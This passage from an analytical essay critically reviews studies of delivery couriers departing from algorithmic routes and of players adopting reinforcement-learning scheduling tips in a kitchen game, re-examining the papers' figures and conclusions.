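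The 1.65 figure is not evidence that algorithmic recommendations are "influential", as the paper's abstract calls them. Anyone who plans a few stops ahead will often choose the same next stop as a solver without seeing its answer.

Always going to the nearest remaining stop is the routing version of the greedy rule for packing a knapsack, and it can fail in the same way. A courier on a straight road might have one stop 1 km to the east, another 2 km to the west and a third 6 km to the east. Under this rule, the courier drives 1 km east, 3 km back west and then 8 km east, a total of 12 km. Starting with the western stop and then heading east takes 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 km. The longer route gets the first delivery done sooner, and Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, who call such deliveries quick wins, think this is part of its appeal.

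The preference for nearby stops was stronger when many packages remained and a little weaker among couriers who had worked more days. In the main choice model, couriers were less drawn to the computed stop during the evening rush hour, but in a separate model of whether they went to that stop, they were slightly more likely to go there during rush hour.

Distance had a much larger effect than time, which the researchers called surprising because time is the scarce resource for couriers. Measurement error may partly explain the result. The researchers took distances from a map but had to predict times with a machine-learning model, which explained about 60% of the variation in speed (on a log scale) in data not used to train it. When a regression includes two closely related variables and one is measured less accurately, some of that variable's effect tends to be attributed to the other. Couriers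 who cared only about time could therefore appear to care about distance.

### How much time the couriers lost

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul split the loss into two ratios:

ΔR = predicted time of the courier's route ÷ predicted time of the computed route

ΔT = actual time of the courier's route ÷ predicted time of the courier's route

ΔR measures the effect of choosing another order, and ΔT measures how far the courier overran the prediction for the order he chose. The table gives the median of each as a percentage above 1.

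| Routes | Number | Extra time from the order (ΔR) | Overrun (ΔT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54,390 | 54% | 51% |
| Fewer stops | 29,176 | 29% | 63% |
| More stops | 25,214 | 80% | 44% |
| Courier with over 11 days' work | 44,698 | 54% | 48% |
| Courier with 11 days or fewer | 9,692 | 55% | 72% |
| No hop shorter than 100 m | 14,936 | 24% | 37% |

The paper concludes that deviations usually harm performance and that they do more harm when inexperienced couriers make them. The table gives little support for the second point, because the typical loss from the order was almost the same in both groups. New couriers had a higher average ΔR (2.25 against 1.83), but only because of a few extremely bad routes. The clearer difference is that new couriers took longer to complete whatever route they chose.

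As for the harm, ΔR is almost bound to be above 1, because the computed route is by definition the one with the lowest predicted time. Any other order looks worse unless the predictions change during the day. ΔR was 1 or less on 6.2% of the routes, which the paper presents as a sign that couriers can sometimes beat the algorithm. But even a courier with good private information would normally get a ΔR above 1, because the predictions don't include that information.

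Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul argue that if couriers were avoiding traffic that the model had missed, routes with a high ΔR should have finished faster than predicted, with ΔT below 1. But they found no correlation between ΔR and ΔT.

The shop example shows why this answer is incomplete. The courier who leaves the shop until last has a ΔR of 30/24, or 1.25, and a ΔT of 33/30, or 1.10. Both ratios suggest a loss, but she saved 12 minutes. The planned route would have taken 45 minutes instead of the predicted 24, and neither ratio includes the 45 because she never drove that route.

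The predictions may also be least reliable for the moves couriers avoid. The speed model learned from about 750,000 moves couriers had made between stops. If couriers stay away from a street because it is always blocked in the morning, the model has few records of slow trips there and may predict a normal speed. The solver then chooses the street because it looks fast.

The predicted times were also much too low for very short hops. Half of the hops under 100 metres took more than seven times as long as predicted, probably because most of that time went on handing over the parcel. A courier hands over the same parcels whatever the route, so leaving out some of this time exaggerates the percentage of time lost by leaving the computed route. Suppose the predictions are 20 minutes for the computed route and 31 for the courier's, a loss of 55%. If both leave out 20 minutes of handovers, the true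 times are 40 and 51 minutes and the loss is 28%.

Routes without such hops had smaller losses, with a median of 24%. They also tended to have fewer stops, but this does not explain the whole difference. Among routes with more stops, the median loss was 80% overall and 52% for those without short hops.

The overrun is even harder to interpret, because the recorded times include any break shorter than two hours. The method also divides distance by average speed, which underestimates the average time when speeds vary. For example, if half of all 1 km trips are driven at 2 km/h and half at 10 km/h, the average speed of 6 km/h predicts 10 minutes, but the trips take 30 and 6 minutes, an average of 18. An overrun would therefore occur even if every courier drove the computed route, so it does not show, as the paper suggests it does, that couriers lack better information about traffic.

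Drivers deviate more on rounds with many stops, so simply comparing routes with and without deviations would partly compare hard days with easy ones. Comparing each route with its own computed alternative avoids this common error, but it depends on predictions for routes nobody drove. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul acknowledge that their data are observational and recommend experiments. They rely on the great variety of couriers, packages and places to make their account of couriers' preferences believable, which is reasonable for the preference for nearby stops. Variety does not improve the estimate of lost time, because more routes do not correct an error that affects all the predictions.

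### Drivers who had a real plan

In a 2018 project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Li and Phillips studied 55,525 routes from a year of deliveries by a large soft-drink company in Mexico and the United States. Their data included both the planned order of stops and the order drivers followed.

| | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stops per route | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| Routes that departed from the plan | 45.8% | 79.8% |
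| Extra distance on those routes | 12.1% | 1.7% |

Drivers departed from the plan on 75.1% of all routes. (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite this as 75% of deliveries.) On these routes, drivers changed an average of more than half of the links between stops, but the routes were only 2.6% longer than planned, measured in straight lines between stops.

Drivers in Mexico followed the planned route more often than drivers in the United States, but added more distance when they left it. Multiplying the share of routes with deviations by the extra distance on those routes gives about 5.5% of extra distance across all Mexican routes and 1.4% across all American ones. A manager who looked only at how often drivers followed the plan would have mistakenly thought deviations were the bigger problem in the United States.

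The 2.6% is far below the 54% in Shanghai, but the two figures measure different things. Li and Phillips compared distances, which do not depend on predicted speeds, and their drivers started from a plan. A driver who changes part of a good plan may keep most of its quality, an advantage that a courier building a route one stop at a time does not have.

Li and Phillips conclude that the departures were "not adding economic value". That goes further than their evidence, since a longer route may take less time, as in the shop example. But they also found that drivers were more likely to deviate, and added proportionally more distance, on routes with more customers. This fits the pattern in Shanghai and suggests that at least some departures on routes with many customers are planning errors.

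More recent work has concentrated on predicting departures. In *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning*, Konovalenko, Hvattum and Iversen (2025) analysed more than 20,000 routes to develop a model intended for a Norwegian logistics company. They report predictions 19% more accurate than those of existing methods. Such predictions can help the company anticipate when a driver will leave the planned route, but they don't assess whether the driver should leave it.

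Records like those published in *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) could help with the second question. For each route, they give the software's order of stops, the driver's order, the driver's identity and the customers' time windows. As with the Alibaba packers, comparing individuals could help to distinguish deviations based on private information from those based on habit. If several drivers independently postpone the same address, the reason is probably something about the address, such as a locked gate.

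### Copying routes or learning constraints

Amazon's 2021 Last Mile Routing Research Challenge treated drivers' departures from planned routes as a source of knowledge. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), Amazon's drivers often left the routes its software had planned, and the organizers gave entrants routes that experienced drivers had driven. Entrants had to predict the order in which a driver would visit a given set of stops. *Urban context and delivery performance* (2024) reports that the public data contain 9,184 routes from five US cities.

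The drivers tended to finish one zone before starting the next, even when another order was faster by the estimated travel times. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) reports that rules about zones improved predictions of new routes compared with learning travel costs alone. Working zone by zone may save time that the estimates miss, or it may be easier to keep track of.

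*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) gives an example from the Amazon data in which the fastest route takes 172 minutes of travel, the driver's takes 177, and a compromise close to the driver's takes 174.5. The extra five minutes may be worthwhile for a safer or simpler round, but the paper criticizes Amazon's routing challenge for not asking entrants to keep costs down.

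Deutsche Post uses drivers' records more selectively. According to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, the company's method learns from past deliveries which moves between stops are feasible. In the four-stop example, such a method might learn that the courier never visits the shop early in the morning, and a solver could then find the best order that meets this constraint. The company would keep the courier's knowledge of opening hours without copying his choices on the rest of the round.

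*Can Routing Systems Surpass the Routing Knowledge of an Experienced Driver* (Leonardi and Yamada, 2017) reports trials of routing software for city deliveries. The software generally did not beat an experienced driver on distance, time or cost. In some cases, manual work on the software's routes led to substantial savings. Solvers have improved since then, but even a better solver can't account for a shop's opening hours unless someone enters them.

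Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest showing couriers only the two or three best next stops and hiding the rest, to prevent very bad choices while leaving some freedom. They have not tested this. In the four-stop example, two options at each step would let the courier put off the shop, provided she knew its hours. But she could not see the other remaining stops, so she would find it harder to judge whether postponing a stop would mean a long drive back later.

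## Scheduling tips in a simulated kitchen

A one-line rule leaves people more to decide than a list of the next few stops would leave a courier, because they have to build a whole plan around it. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, tested such rules, which they call tips, in a game about running a kitchen. Most people refused the most useful tip at first.

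A tip is a partial suggestion. Many schedules fit it, some good and some bad, so it has no completion time of its own. Players therefore can't compare it with their own schedule and keep whichever is better, as people could in the knapsack experiments, and researchers can't calculate how far a player's result fell short of it.

### Four burgers and three workers

Participants had to get four burgers made as quickly as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order. Whenever a worker is free, the player gives him a task or leaves him idle. The workers differ in speed, measured in ticks of the game's clock:

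| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The game is a version of the job shop scheduling problem. Players learned how fast a worker did a task only by assigning him that task. Nothing was random, so what they learned in one round held in the next.

Giving every idle worker something to do is the greedy choice, and it can backfire. If the server starts cooking, he is busy for 12 ticks, long enough for the chef to cook three burgers. With all three workers, the best schedule takes 20 ticks and sometimes leaves the server waiting for a burger to plate. Without the chef, the best schedule takes 34 ticks and has the server cook two of the four burgers.

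### Finding the rule with the largest gain

The algorithm needed records of ordinary play, so Bastani and colleagues first had 355 people play without tips. It then worked in four steps:

1. A program learned to play well through trial and error in simulated games, a method called reinforcement learning.
2. A second program learned to estimate a quantity Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. Here Q is minus the number of ticks still needed if the player takes action a and plays expertly from then on.
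3. The algorithm went through the recorded games and, wherever a candidate rule applied, replaced the player's action with the rule's.
4. It chose the rule with the largest estimated gain, after discarding rules that rarely applied or that often contradicted expert play.

The gain is an average over the recorded games:

gain = average of the sum, over all moments in a game, of [Q(s, action under the rule) − Q(s, player's action)].

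Suppose a player leaves the server idle, after which an expert could still finish the game in 37 ticks. If the server had started cooking instead, an expert could have finished in 35. The rule gains 2 ticks at that moment, and nothing when it doesn't apply or the player already did what it recommends.

The method gives high scores to actions with large consequences, even if those consequences come much later. But it scores each action as though an expert played the rest of the game, so a tip can score well and still help little if ordinary players cannot find the moves that should follow it. It also ignores the chance that people will refuse the tip and assumes that following it will not greatly change the situations they meet.

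Bastani and colleagues compared the algorithm's tips with tips from two other sources. One was the earlier players, who picked the most helpful tip from a list of 13 or 14 after finishing their own games. The other was a simpler program that looked for actions common in expert play, regardless of how much time they saved.

| Source | All three workers | Without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
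| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Frequency count | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

The earlier players' list always included the algorithm's tip, so they could pick it. The best performers among them chose the same tips as everyone else.

### Three rounds with a full kitchen

New participants from Mechanical Turk then played with one of the three tips or none, and earned larger bonuses for finishing faster. In the easier version, 1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers. In the last round, people given the algorithm's tip averaged 22.99 ticks, compared with 23.86 for those given no tip. These averages come from the *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, while the main paper gives 22.5 for the algorithm's tip. Of the people given the algorithm's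 tip, 35% found the 20-tick schedule, compared with 24–29% in the other groups.

The earlier players' tips were not consistently better than no tip here, although the paper describes them that way. People advised to leave some workers idle averaged 24.06 ticks. That advice is correct, but it doesn't specify which workers to leave idle or when.

### When the chef leaves

In the harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with the full kitchen and then four without the chef. Before the chef left, they had learned that the server should not cook. They then read in the instructions that the best strategy had changed, and those in the algorithm's group also read that the server should cook twice.

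The table shows average ticks in the four rounds without the chef.

| Round | No tip | Algorithm | Earlier players | Frequency count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.73 | 38.19 | 38.26 | 38.74 |
| 2 | 38.21 | 37.77 | 37.85 | 38.38 |
| 3 | 38.17 | 37.25 | 37.62 | 38.42 |
| 4 | 37.82 | 37.14 | 37.62 | 38.37 |

The algorithm's tip did best, but by the last round it saved an average of only 0.68 ticks compared with no tip, or about 2% of the completion time. Bastani and colleagues write that people without a tip needed four rounds to reach the algorithm group's starting level. But by the averages in the table, they had almost reached it in the second round and passed it in the third.

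The groups differed much more in their best results than in their averages. In the last round, 19% of the people given the algorithm's tip found the 34-tick schedule, compared with under 1% in every other group. The other 81% must have averaged about 37.9 ticks, since the whole group averaged 37.14 (0.19 × 34 + 0.81 × 37.9 ≈ 37.14). People who had no tip averaged almost the same, at 37.82. The tip apparently helped a minority a lot and most others very little, although that minority may have included the best players, who would have improved the group's average even without it.

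Only about half of the people who began the harder version completed it and passed the checks. This could bias the comparison if the tip affected who finished. The algorithm's group ended with 247 people and the other three with about 255 each, so there is no obvious sign that the tip had this effect.

### Why the best tip looked wrong

Lee and Sinchaisri report in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* that 24–48% of people followed the algorithm's tip, depending on the round, while 83–88% followed the tip from earlier players. Compliance with the algorithm's tip roughly doubled over the four rounds as people gained experience.

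The higher figure is weak evidence that the earlier players' tip influenced people, because those who got no tip had the server cook once about as often.

A careful player who worked from the speeds alone could reasonably have rejected the algorithm's tip, even though it was the best one. By the speeds in the paper, a schedule in which the server cooks once could finish in 27 ticks, while one in which he cooks twice would need at least 28. But Lee and Sinchaisri give 35 ticks as attainable with the server cooking once and 34 with him cooking twice, so the game evidently counted time in some way that the speeds leave out.

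The game did not reveal where a tip came from, so a general dislike of algorithms does not explain the refusals. In a pilot, Bastani and colleagues told some of the 90 participants that the tip came from an AI. This made no significant difference to compliance or speed, though a pilot this small could have missed a modest effect.

### Correct advice that made people slower

People advised to have the sous-chef plate twice finished half a tick slower than people given no tip. The advice was correct, because the best schedule has him plate two burgers. But plating comes near the end, when the player can do little to speed up the rest, and the tip does not address cooking, which takes most of the time.

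Having the server cook twice freed the sous-chef to plate later. People given the algorithm's tip became more likely to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once. Both are part of the best schedule, but neither was in the tip. People given the plating tip did not discover the cooking rule. Bastani and colleagues take this as evidence that a good tip leads people towards the rest of the solution.

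A person can carry out a full suggestion without understanding it, but a tip has to let the person work out the rest. Giving several tips at once did not solve this problem in pilot tests, because people could not put the combinations into practice.

### Paying people to follow the tip

Bastani and colleagues then tried to raise compliance, in an experiment with 1,496 new participants. All of them received the algorithm's tip, and four groups also received some encouragement:

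- One group earned the maximum bonus for having the server cook twice in the first two rounds without the chef, however long the round took.
- Another read that most of the best players had followed the tip.
- A third got both the payment and the message.
- The last group began with "server should cook once" as a stepping stone.

In the final round, after the payments had ended, compliance was 18 percentage points higher in the paid group than in the group given only the tip. It was 8 points higher with the message and 13 points higher with both. The stepping stone made no meaningful difference, and comments suggest it confused people.

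Speed improved less clearly. The paid group finished 0.4 ticks sooner than people with the tip alone, but the group with both the payment and the message finished only 0.01 ticks sooner, and the message by itself did not help. Bastani and colleagues conclude that raising compliance may not improve performance, because people who comply still have to work out the other moves.

That conclusion is plausible, but the small average gain in the paid group may reflect a large gain for the extra people who followed the tip. If 18 more people in every 100 followed it and the average fell by 0.4 ticks, those 18 saved about 2.2 ticks each on average, when the typical player was only about 3 ticks from the optimum. However, the 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.2, and the result for the group with both incentives suggests a saving close to zero, so it remains uncertain how much people gain when they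 are persuaded to follow the tip.

### Rules, directions, options and advice to ignore

To find out why people had not adopted the tip, Lee and Sinchaisri analysed the comments of the 247 people in the original algorithm group. They found four ways of reading it:

- **As a rule.** One player wrote, "I thought of it as a rule and not a tip." He had the server cook twice in all four rounds and reached 34 ticks in three of them.
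- **As a general direction.** Another took it as a reminder to use the server more for cooking, without trying to follow it exactly at first. She took 38 ticks in the first round and 34 in each of the others.
- **As an option to try.** A third followed the tip once, took 41 ticks, dropped it and then took 38 ticks every time.
- **As advice to ignore, at least at first.** A fourth ignored it for two rounds and took 38 ticks in each. After running into trouble, this player tried the tip and finished in 34 ticks twice.

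The player who gave up after 41 ticks had tested both the tip and his own first attempt at using it. A bad result could mean that the tip was wrong or that he had arranged the other tasks badly, and he couldn't tell which from one round. A person who tests a complete packing or route doesn't have this problem, because it specifies every move.

### Three barriers

Lee and Sinchaisri then ran the game with 60 new participants, all of whom received the algorithm's tip. Before each round without the chef, they asked participants whether they intended to follow the tip, and afterwards what had kept them from following it. The table shows how many people agreed with each reason and how it correlated with their intention to follow the tip in the last three rounds. A negative correlation means people who agreed with the reason were less inclined to follow the tip.

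| Reason | Agreed | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tip felt counterintuitive | 65% | −0.33 | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Following it had led to bad results | 57% | −0.36 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| It was hard to see how to use it | 47% | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Trying it might reduce pay | 57% | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| They lost track of the server's cooking | 38% | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
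| The meaning was unclear | 25% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The first three reasons stand out because they are linked to intention, but they aren't necessarily the most common. More people worried about their pay than found the tip hard to use. None of the three was clearly linked to intention in the first round, which suggests that experience with the tip mattered. But people gave their reasons after the game, so some who had already abandoned the tip may have been justifying themselves.

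People can trust a tip and still fail to follow it because they don't know how to carry it out. A player can believe that the server should cook twice without seeing what the sous-chef should do meanwhile, just as a warehouse packer can accept that everything fits in a box without seeing how. In the first two rounds without the chef, intending to follow the tip had no significant correlation with having the server cook twice. The correlation was only 0.29 in the third round and 0.32 in the fourth. A manager who saw the server cook only once might conclude that a player distrusted the tip when the player had tried to follow it and failed.

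The worry about pay was also reasonable. Players earned 75 cents for finishing in 34 ticks, 35 cents for 35 or 36, 15 cents for 37 or 38, and nothing for a slower round. Suppose a player can reliably finish in 36 ticks by having the server cook once. Trying the tip may cost them 35 cents in one round, but finding the 34-tick schedule would earn them 40 cents more in every later round. If three rounds remain after the attempt, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 35 ÷ 120, or 29%. If only one remains, the chance must be above 35 ÷ 40, or 88%. A player who moderately trusts the tip can therefore be right to ignore it late in the game.

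### People who like structure

Lee and Sinchaisri also tested whether a person's attitude to change affects how they respond to a tip. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale between "Explorers", who find structure limiting, and "Developers", who like structure and rules. People nearer the Developer end were less likely to find the tip counterintuitive (r = −0.28) or to see it as a threat to their pay (r = −0.38), and more likely to follow it immediately (r = 0.30).

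This fits the comments from people who took the tip as a rule and built a schedule around it, but the evidence is limited. Developers were not reliably faster, and the scale is a single question that replaces a 34-item questionnaire. Lee and Sinchaisri tested three such scales against 18 outcomes, and two or three of those 54 correlations would look significant by chance. They describe the findings as preliminary.

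### What rejected advice can still do

Even when people reject a tip, it can draw their attention to a part of the problem they would have overlooked. Some players who dismissed the tip returned to it when their own plan stopped improving. Lee and Sinchaisri compare such a tip to a focal point, an option that stands out and so becomes the natural one to try next.

Among players in the second study who thought the tip was flawed, 57% of those who planned to try it and 47% of those who did not plan to follow it agreed that it had highlighted ideas they would not have had otherwise. The paper calls both figures a majority, but 47% is not one, and it represents only eight or nine people. These answers also don't show that the tip made anyone faster. The comments and records of individual players are better evidence that rejected advice can help, though they can't show how often it does.

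An acceptance rate hides these effects because it depends on when researchers measure it and what they count. Someone who ignores the tip for two rounds and then uses it to reach 34 ticks has the same 50% acceptance rate as someone who follows it for two rounds, does badly and gives up.

Two other players show that accepting a tip can be a poor guide to performance. One felt obliged to follow the tip, had the server cook twice in every round, and finished in 36, 37, 36 and 37 ticks. The other lost track of the cooking and never followed the tip, having the server cook once in every round and finishing in 38, 36, 36 and 35 ticks. Under the bonus scheme, the first player earned $1.00 and the second earned $1.20.
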